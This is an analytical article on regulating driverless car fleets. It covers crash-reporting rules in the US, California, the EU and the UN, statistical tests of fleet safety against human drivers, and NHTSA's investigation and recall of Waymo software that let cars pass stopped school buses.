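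The federal order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office. The last approval, dated 6 March 2023, ran for three years. In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would seek an extension. In its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA instead asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. US law generally bars penalties for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid approval, so a long gap could make the order harder to enforce. California requires companies to keep sending the DMV crash reports in the same format even if NHTSA drops its requirement.

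### A broken mirror

Companies must report a driverless car's crash to NHTSA even if it causes $1,000 of damage or less, provided that their car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. For example, a company must report a crash in which its robotaxi clips a parked car and does $400 of damage to the parked car's mirror. If a human driver had reversed into the robotaxi and done the same damage, the company would not have to report it. This exemption reduces paperwork but loses some evidence, because a robotaxi that stops in odd places may be hit more often than it hits anything.

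If the company learns of the damaged mirror on 3 October, it has until 15 November to report it. It would have only five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle had to be towed, or any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The time limit starts when the company learns of the crash, even from an unchecked news story. The order also covers any crash in which the ADS was on during the previous 30 seconds, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before the impact.

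California receives the crash data too. Companies with a deployment permit didn't have to send it to the DMV until April 2026, but they did so voluntarily before then.

In the EU, a company must notify the authorities at once if someone needs medical help, an airbag goes off, or the damage exceeds "a certain threshold", which the European Commission did not specify in its 2022 definition. The company would probably report a broken mirror only as part of a yearly total, if at all.

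Under the UN rules, whether a crash must be reported will depend on how experts define a critical occurrence. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed thresholds based on delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash, for every category of vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A threshold that works for cars may not work for lorries. If an 18-tonne automated lorry travelling at 30 km/h hits a stationary 1.8-tonne car and pushes it forward at about 27 km/h, the lorry slows by less than 3 km/h. The lorry's delta-V would therefore not trigger a report if the threshold were 8 km/h, which is common for ordinary crash recorders.

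Delta-V is even less useful when a car hits a person. A 1.8-tonne car that strikes an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h slows by little more than 1 km/h. NHTSA's rule is better here because it requires a report whenever the car strikes a pedestrian, however little the car slows.

### A stranded car

If a robotaxi stops at a dark traffic light and blocks a bus for 40 minutes until an employee drives it away, the company does not have to report the incident to NHTSA, because the robotaxi hit nothing. The agency can still use information about such incidents to open a defect investigation.

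California would get a report because a person had to move the car. The report would give the length of the stop, the road's speed limit and what the company tried before sending someone. It would also say whether the car blocked an emergency crew or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time, which can reveal a fleet-wide failure. The Assembly committee notes that before these rules, the DMV heard about immobilised cars only through social media and the news.

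An EU authority would probably learn of the stop from the yearly report, which covers system failures that lead the car to request help from a remote operator. The one-month reporting deadline applies when a car fails to reach its stopped state, but this car did stop, though in a bad place. The UN rules have the same gap.

Yearly averages can also hide failures that happen close together. Waymo's fleet had 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout, which comes to about eight per million miles when averaged over the 200 million miles it now drives in a year. A regulator that saw only this average couldn't tell that the stops had all happened in one city within a few hours.

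### A near miss

Finally, suppose the robotaxi brakes hard and stops half a metre short of a cyclist. The company doesn't have to report this to NHTSA unless someone else crashes as a result. If a driver behind swerved into a lamp post, the company would have to report that crash if the robotaxi's braking contributed to it or somebody alleged that it did.

California collects reports of hard braking only from companies testing under a permit, and only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A company must report when a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h) of speed. The report covers where the car braked, what it detected and how much speed it lost. The permit and speed-limit conditions exclude robotaxis in commercial service and all 25 mph streets, where cars meet many of the cyclists and pedestrians.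 The DMV can still ask about a particular case. Covington describes a "Preliminary Information Notice" that requires a company to provide information about risky behaviour, but the DMV would first have to know about the behaviour.

The EU's definition of a non-critical occurrence includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, but the list for the yearly report has no separate entry for near misses. If a near miss reveals a serious new hazard and the company changes its software to remove it, the company must report this within a month.

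Failures that the car handles by itself can also go unreported. In California, a company must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. If a driverless car loses its main computer and parks safely on the backup, no test driver has taken over, so the rule, as the committee describes it, may not apply. Regulators need to count these failures to check a company's predicted failure rates. The EU's yearly report covers more of them, but only those where the car asked an operator to intervene.

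California's new reports replace its disengagement reports, in which companies listed each time the automated system switched off because of a fault or a test driver took over for safety. The change is probably an improvement, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a bold one in the same car. A low number of disengagements could therefore mean either good software or a driver who waited too long to take over.

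### What the car records around a crash

The quality of a written report depends on the data behind it. An ordinary event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash. An automated driving system also needs a record of its own actions, such as when it was on and when it began a fallback.

In the 2022 EU rules, the Commission recommends enough storage for 2,500 time-stamped entries, which it equates with six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. A robotaxi that works most of the day might log 50 a day and fill the memory in 50 days. If the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, an investigator who arrives three months after an incident will find the relevant ones gone. An authority should therefore ask how long the record lasts in the fleet's busiest car.

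Images show things that the software missed. In May 2026, UN experts proposed requiring vehicles to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the forum amended the data recording specifications again when it adopted Regulation 185 in June, so the adopted figure may differ.

Seven seconds of images would be enough for many crashes. At 50 km/h a car covers 97 metres in that time, so the images would show the street well before a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. They would be less useful when the cause came earlier. If mud had covered a camera for ten minutes, they would show the mud but not when it arrived. NHTSA's order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the ADS switches off, but if it switched off 20 seconds before the impact, the images would not show what was happening then.

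The 7 seconds recorded after an impact may matter even more in a driverless car, because it may move again after stopping, as Cruise's did. If a car stayed still for ten seconds after an impact and then dragged someone, the recording would end before the car moved, unless the movement triggered a new one. The recorder should keep running until the car has been stationary for some time or a person has taken charge of it.

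Access to the data also differs. Under the EU rules, the company must provide instructions for reading the recorder and protect its contents against erasure. Authorities can also request the data behind a company's reports. In California, the DMV may follow up a police notice by asking for video, the car's speed, its distance from objects in its path, and the steering and braking commands. Comparing the commands with the speed can help locate a fault. If the ADS commanded full braking and the car slowed only gently, the fault is likely to be in the brakes, while a late command suggests a problem in detection or planning.

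The UN rules on collecting crash and failure data still have gaps. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed several on GlobalAutoRegs, including that the rules don't specify references for how to retrieve the data.

### Can near misses predict crashes?

Crash and injury counts are lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as counts of near misses and risky manoeuvres, are meant to give earlier warning. Both are safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measures that companies or regulators use to track safety in operation.

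Leading indicators such as near misses can help a small fleet because they are more frequent than crashes. An increase from four crashes in one quarter to six in the next may well be due to chance, but an increase from 400 near misses to 600 is very unlikely to be. The increase is a useful warning only if near misses and crashes have the same causes.

In October 2026 the Commission presented a test of several indicators to the UN group. The test used data from SHRP2, a large US study of ordinary people driving cars fitted with cameras and other instruments. The dataset contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators included distance headway, which is the distance to the vehicle in front, and time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision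 of four seconds.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance headway distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1.

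The two measures fail in different situations. A driver five metres behind a lorry at 100 km/h is in danger, but if both vehicles hold the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. Distance headway flags this case, which may partly explain its higher score. But it also flags every car queuing at a red light, unless engineers take speed into account.

Because crashes are so rare, an indicator with an AUC of 0.883 would raise mostly false alarms. It might catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If 100 out of a million stretches of driving end in a crash, it would flag 80 of those and about 200,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real. That rules it out as an alarm for single events, though it might help show whether a whole fleet is getting better or worse.

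The score also depends on how long before the crash the researchers took the measurement. Just before a rear-end crash, the gap between the two cars is bound to be small, so an indicator that detects the small gap has not predicted much. A regulator should ask how well the indicator works several seconds, or several weeks, before a crash.

### Why human near misses may be a poor guide

SHRP2 recorded human drivers, and the same gap can mean different things for a person and an ADS. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking, while an ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels about 4 metres. A ten-metre gap is therefore a sign of danger for a human driver, but might be acceptable for the ADS if both vehicles can brake equally hard.

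The opposite error, failing to record a real near miss, is more worrying. A company normally calculates these indicators from the car's own sensors. If the ADS never detects a cyclist, it records no small distance and no near miss, however close the car passes. Cars that are worse at detecting other road users would then appear safer. To guard against this, a regulator could have someone check a random sample of video, or run the recordings through separate detection software.

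Driverless cars may also crash in different ways from cars with drivers. The Assembly committee cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. If other drivers were running into the automated cars, an automated car's distance to the vehicle in front would be a poor measure of the risk. A better measure would be how often the driver behind has to brake hard. It would also show when a company had improved its headway figures by making its cars brake too readily.

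The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data. The most informative test would use driverless fleets to check whether software versions with more near misses later have more crashes.

### Trade secrets

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in a crash report: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. It treats nothing else on the form as confidential, reasoning that police forces and public databases already make such information widely available.

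The three exceptions cover much of what an outsider would want to know. Without that information, a reader might learn that a robotaxi hit a cyclist at a junction, but not how it happened, whether the car was designed to drive there, or whether the same software had done it before. The exceptions also make mistakes harder to correct. According to NHTSA, companies have sometimes reported a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse. Some reports list the type as "Unknown, see Narrative", which doesn't help the public if the company has had the narrative blacked out.

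Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account can show competitors how a system works, and a company that expects every near miss to make the news may look less hard for them. Covington reports that commenters in California worried about the DMV showing their safety cases to outside experts. The DMV replied that contracts would keep those experts from disclosing anything. The United Kingdom has criticised the limited scope of confidentiality in the UN rules, and the Commission has proposed specific rules for sharing fleet data.

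These are strong reasons to keep source code and test methods confidential, but weak reasons to withhold how long a car was stopped or whether it was inside its ODD. A competitor gains little from learning that a robotaxi blocked a tram for 40 minutes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish mileage, crash details, ODD status and stoppages, and to share the technical analysis and most near-miss data only with the regulator.

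Public trust also depends on more than what the regulator knows privately. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, according to the Assembly committee. In the same poll, 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. These results support stronger rules in general, but they don't show that any particular data should be published.

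### How much reporting is too much?

NHTSA says its 2025 changes cut paperwork while keeping the information that matters most for safety. It estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. The public loses nothing from some of these cuts, such as no longer requiring several companies to report the same crash when none has anything to add.

Other reductions in reporting remove a check. Companies once had to update their reports at fixed intervals, and Cruise mentioned the dragging in a 30-day report. Now a company files an update only when it receives important new information, and has until the 15th of the following month. If a company leaves such a fact out of its five-day report, no scheduled second report will prompt it to reconsider.

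NHTSA estimates that reporting costs a modest $2.4 million or so a year in total, or roughly $22,000 per company, including reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems. That estimate may be too high, because the agency expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, while the Assembly committee counted 927 reported crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Companies can fairly complain that California's reports overlap with federal and local ones, as Covington notes, but California reduces the extra work by using the federal format for crashes.

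It is harder to settle how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. A high threshold keeps minor scrapes from obscuring the serious cases, but a low one can reveal a pattern before anyone gets hurt. Companies also need to be able to tell whether an event meets the threshold. The United Kingdom complained in October that the UN definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, and that the reporting templates had missing rows and undefined units. Two companies could fill in such a template honestly and still produce figures that can't be compared.

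The Commission wants objective, measurable criteria, which would improve consistency and could also reduce the reporting burden. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. A car's computer can count hard stops, camera failures and switches to a backup system without a lawyer's review. A regulator could therefore ask for automatic monthly counts of these minor events, with the miles driven and the software version. It could require a written account only when someone is hurt, a car blocks an emergency crew or a count suddenly rises.

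## Deciding from the data whether a fleet is safe enough

A regulator can calculate a fleet's crash rate by dividing its number of crashes by the miles it drove. The regulator then has to decide whether the rate is low enough and how much of it is due to chance.

### How much a clean record proves

A fleet with no serious crashes may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to have one. Statisticians usually model crash counts with the Poisson distribution. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, this assumes that crashes happen independently and that the expected number grows in proportion to the distance. If the true rate is r crashes per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

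P(0) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is

r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives a million miles without a crash, regulators can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below three per million miles.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, used this calculation to find how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. It took a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at the bottom of the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the years since 2014. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.

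Waymo has almost driven that far, but the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to 435 million miles. Even then, driving the required distance would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. If its death rate were 20% lower than theirs, demonstrating any improvement would take about 5 billion miles, or 25 years at Waymo's present pace. Liu and colleagues also estimate that a meaningful evaluation would take billions of miles.

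### Five crashes instead of twenty

Less severe crashes happen more often, so regulators can use them to judge a fleet sooner. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the distance a fleet drove, and the fleet had five. The ratio is 0.25, but it is uncertain because a fleet that averages five serious crashes a year may have three in one year and eight in the next.

To allow for luck, a statistician works out which long-run averages are compatible with a count of five. If the average were 11.7, five or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 1.6, five or more would be equally rare. Dividing both averages by 20 gives a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. The fleet is almost certainly doing better than the human benchmark, but the reduction could be from 42% to 92%.

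A fleet's crash rate and the human crash rate it is compared with have to use the same unit. Waymo notes that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the fair benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make an average fleet look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

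### What a new software version has proved

Suppose a company releases new software, which then drives without a serious crash for the distance in which human drivers would average one. The upper limit is 3 divided by 1, so the new version could still have serious crashes at three times the human rate.

Waymo puts the human rate of crashes causing serious injury or death at 0.21 per million miles in the places where it drives. A new software version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to bring the upper limit of its estimated rate down to the human one. Waymo's whole fleet would take nearly four weeks to drive that far, so a company of that size that updated its software every two weeks would replace each version before data on serious crashes alone could show that it met the human rate.

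Crashes that cause any injury are more useful evidence. Over the distance Waymo's fleet drives in two weeks, human drivers would have about 29 of these crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about five at their usual rate. Five crashes would be good evidence that the new version was safer than human drivers, but weak evidence that it was as safe as the previous version. Cars running software with twice the usual crash rate would still have seven or fewer injury crashes in nearly one two-week period in five.

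Waymo's published figures combine all its software versions. The company argues that dividing the miles by version reduces statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet is growing, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. It also says it assesses each release separately before deployment. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but a regulator making a decision about the software now on the road should ask for crashes and miles by version, and rely mainly on scenario and fault tests while the version is new. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates by version because NHTSA lets companies keep the version number confidential.

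### The largest comparisons

Waymo is the only company that publishes data on enough miles for a good comparison with human drivers. Its researchers have published two studies in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by crash type. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

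Waymo's latest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its published percentages imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and 183 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,024.

Insurance claims are another way to measure safety. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

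The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers pay for. The researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Only 22% of the crashes met that test, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

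The intervals for Waymo's own figures below come from applying the method above to its counts and treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Comparison | Who paid or took part | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |
| | | | Any injury | 82% (79–85%) |
| Insurance claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% (significant) |
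| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (60–75%) |
| | | | Any injury | 81% (68–89%) |

These studies cover many of the same cars and miles. Even Teoh and colleagues had to get their mileage from Waymo, but they selected the crashes and the benchmark themselves, so their agreement with Waymo on injuries adds considerable support to that finding.

Adjusting for how much Waymo drove in each city barely changes the overall reduction, from 68% to 67%. The adjustment applies each city's human crash rate to the miles Waymo drove there, which gives about 192 expected crashes. The results differ between cities, though. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two Waymo crashes.

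Other companies' records support much weaker conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found 41 comparable driverless crashes by Cruise but had no mileage data, so they could not calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across all companies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But two fleets with the same mix could have crash rates that differ tenfold, so this comparison can't show how often driverless cars crash.

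### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls that bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

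The UN rules set the standard as a competent and careful driver. A regulator can at least test how much Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on how careful those drivers are. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. If careful drivers had half as many as the benchmark, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. If they had a fifth as many, it would be only about 11% lower.

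The choice of streets also affects the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach matches its routes better but relies on more modelling, so a regulator should ask to see the result against both benchmarks.

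Ignoring the time of day probably biases the comparison in the other direction, against robotaxis. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 am, at 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends, according to *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study of 127 million miles. Waymo's main comparison ignores the hour because the human mileage data are annual averages. If robotaxis drive more at night than other cars do, that comparison understates their advantage. The time-of-day study found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury and airbag crashes than the human benchmark in every period. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the journal has accepted its research on time and location.

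Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for many of the latter. Neither study covers freeways, so regulators can't use them to judge how safely the cars drive there. Waymo's five cities also get very little snow.

### Unreported crashes and empty cars

People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises its benchmark to include them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

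In September 2026 Waymo claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That figure is the difference between an estimated 1,024 crashes and 183 recorded ones, and it falls to 513 without the correction for underreporting. Leaving the correction out would be unfair to Waymo, because its own count includes injuries that a human driver might not have reported. But the correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place, so 841 is a reasonable central estimate but "at least" is too strong.

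Robotaxis are also often empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes were empty. Jang finds that someone was injured in 14% of comparable driverless crashes when the car was empty and 44% when it was occupied, versus 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often crashes cause injury.

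Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the improvement. Towing would be a worse check. Jang counts 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because operators tow cars that can't restart by themselves, even after light damage.

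Empty driving also adds traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. The net effect depends on what the rides replace. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce injury crashes. If a ride replaces a bus trip and the bus runs anyway, every mile adds some risk.

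### Fault, deaths and blocked ambulances

Waymo counts all crashes regardless of fault, so its total rises even when someone hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for that result just includes no difference.

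Waymo declines to publish who was at fault in its crashes because fault is a legal question, and it points to insurance claims instead. Claims are a fair substitute for liability, but a regulator shouldn't exclude crashes that were someone else's fault. A driver who hits a robotaxi from behind may be legally to blame even if the robotaxi braked for no reason.

Deaths are too rare for these studies to show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would have been only about 1.1, so the upper limit on Waymo's rate is 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure and says it hasn't driven enough to analyse them separately. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all the crashes when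 it replaced the driver who started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is useful evidence about those crashes, but not about deaths that a new kind of software error might cause. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about six fatal involvements, so the company's actual count would already be informative and it should publish it.

Driverless cars can cause harm without crashing. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. During the San Francisco blackout, a disabled robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. That delay doesn't count toward a crash rate, even if it harms the patient. Waymo says its figures include collisions with its stopped cars, but that leaves out delays. A regulator needs a separate measure with its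 own limit, such as minutes of delay to emergency vehicles per million miles. It shouldn't let a company offset blocked ambulances against avoided collisions, because the company could often prevent both.

### Watching the data without false alarms

A regulator that keeps checking a safe fleet will eventually see a week with unusually many crashes. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever the weekly crash count exceeds a level that a safe fleet would exceed in 5% of weeks. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%.

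The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests in the 1940s that allow for repeated checks. In one version, E is the number of crashes expected so far at an acceptable rate, and X is the number that have happened. The regulator calculates a score:

S = 2^X × e^(−E)

The score is how many times more likely the data are if the fleet crashes at twice the acceptable rate than if it crashes at the acceptable rate. Each crash doubles the score, and each mile without a crash reduces it slightly. The regulator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, which happens when the number of crashes, X, is at least 4.3 + 1.44E, where E is the number expected at the acceptable rate.

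If the fleet's rate is acceptable, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the regulator checks. For the same reason, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, because her average holding stays at £1.

Waymo's figures can be used to test the rule. An earlier edition, to March 2026, implies 156 injury crashes in 220.6 million miles, or 0.71 per million. At that rate, the fleet would have about 36 over the next 50.7 million miles, and the rule would trigger an alarm at 57. The June edition adds only about 27 over those miles, although revisions to older data could change that slightly. If the crash rate had doubled in April, the rule would typically have detected it after about 11 million miles, or less than three weeks.

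The same rule would take nearly three years to detect a doubling in Waymo's serious-injury crashes, because there are so few of them. The regulator should also base the acceptable rate on the fleet's own record. If it used the human benchmark, Waymo's injury crashes could increase fivefold and would probably never trigger an alarm.

Another problem is that a long good record pushes the score close to zero. After Waymo's good quarter, it would take about 30 more injury crashes in quick succession to set off the alarm. The regulator can fix this by resetting the score to 1 with each major software version. Each reset adds a new false-alarm risk of up to 5%, so 20 versions a year could cause an average of one false alarm a year. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a request for data rather than an immediate suspension.

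The rule also assumes that crashes are independent. A blackout or a faulty update can cause several at once and set off the alarm even if the usual rate hasn't changed, but the regulator would want to investigate those crashes anyway.

### How a good average can hide a defect

An overall crash rate mostly reflects common situations, so a fleet can have a very low rate and still handle one rare situation badly. Waymo's failures around stopped school buses, which the next section covers, are an example.

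Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus 10,000 times a quarter and illegally passes it 200 times. If one in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child who steps out in front of the car, the defect causes an average of one injury every five quarters, which nobody would notice among 27 injury crashes a quarter. But 200 violations is a failure rate of 2%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%, which is clear evidence of a defect before any child gets hurt. The regulator therefore has to divide failures by encounters with stopped school buses instead of by total miles.

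Breaking down the crashes by type can also reveal a weakness. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the benchmark's. Waymo may simply be less able to prevent crashes that other drivers cause, but a regulator could check how often its cars had braked hard without a good reason.

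Categories with few crashes need more caution. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but that figure came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Over far more miles, Waymo reports nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had. A regulator that checks nine crash types in five cities makes 45 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about two will look alarming by chance. Before concluding that the software has a defect, the regulator should read the crash reports behind an unusual figure and look for the same error in several of them.

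## Investigating a defect and checking that the repair worked

When several reports seem to show the same error, a regulator has to find the cause, get the company to repair it and check the repair on the road. In the United States, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation does this work. Federal law requires a recall for any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, including one in driving software, so the office can act even if a car meets every federal standard.

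### From a complaint to a recall query

| Step | What usually starts it | Evidence at that point | What NHTSA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | A complaint, a crash report or a news story | Perhaps a single incident | Ask questions and decide whether to investigate |
| Preliminary evaluation | Signs of a possible defect | The company's answers, videos and test records | Demand information, with daily fines for refusing |
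| Engineering analysis | An evaluation that leaves serious concerns | More incidents, design data and sometimes NHTSA's own tests | Press for a recall, and order one if the company refuses |
| Recall | The company's decision or NHTSA's order | The company's account of the fault and the remedy | Require a remedy and progress reports |
| Recall query | Failures after the repair | Incidents involving repaired cars | Seek a new or wider recall |

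Cases often skip a step. NHTSA moved its inquiry into Tesla's cameras to an engineering analysis after 17 months, but Waymo recalled its software over how its vehicles behaved around school buses during NHTSA's preliminary evaluation. Companies usually act before NHTSA orders a recall. Ordering one takes a long time because the agency must first hear the company's objections and may then have to defend the order in court.

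NHTSA can open an inquiry on very little evidence. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the school-bus case, lists one news report, no crashes and no injuries. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a federal crash report, so NHTSA depends on journalists, schools and the police to report such cases.

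Once an evaluation is open, NHTSA can ask for far more than a crash report contains. On 3 December 2025, it sent Waymo 12 groups of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what remote staff had done. It also requested video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after, with a rendering of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo had to describe every related software change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days.

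The number of encounters may be the most valuable item on that list, because NHTSA needs it to calculate a failure rate. The renderings can show whether a car failed to recognise the bus or recognised it but drove on.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to students getting off, and continued down its other side.

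Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The design for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release.

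Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in these events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars in one school year. In one, a car drove on while a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. It wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", as quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

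On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those hours or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its safety chief told KSAT that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

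Waymo decided on 2 December to hold a recall and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

### What a recall means when the repair is a download

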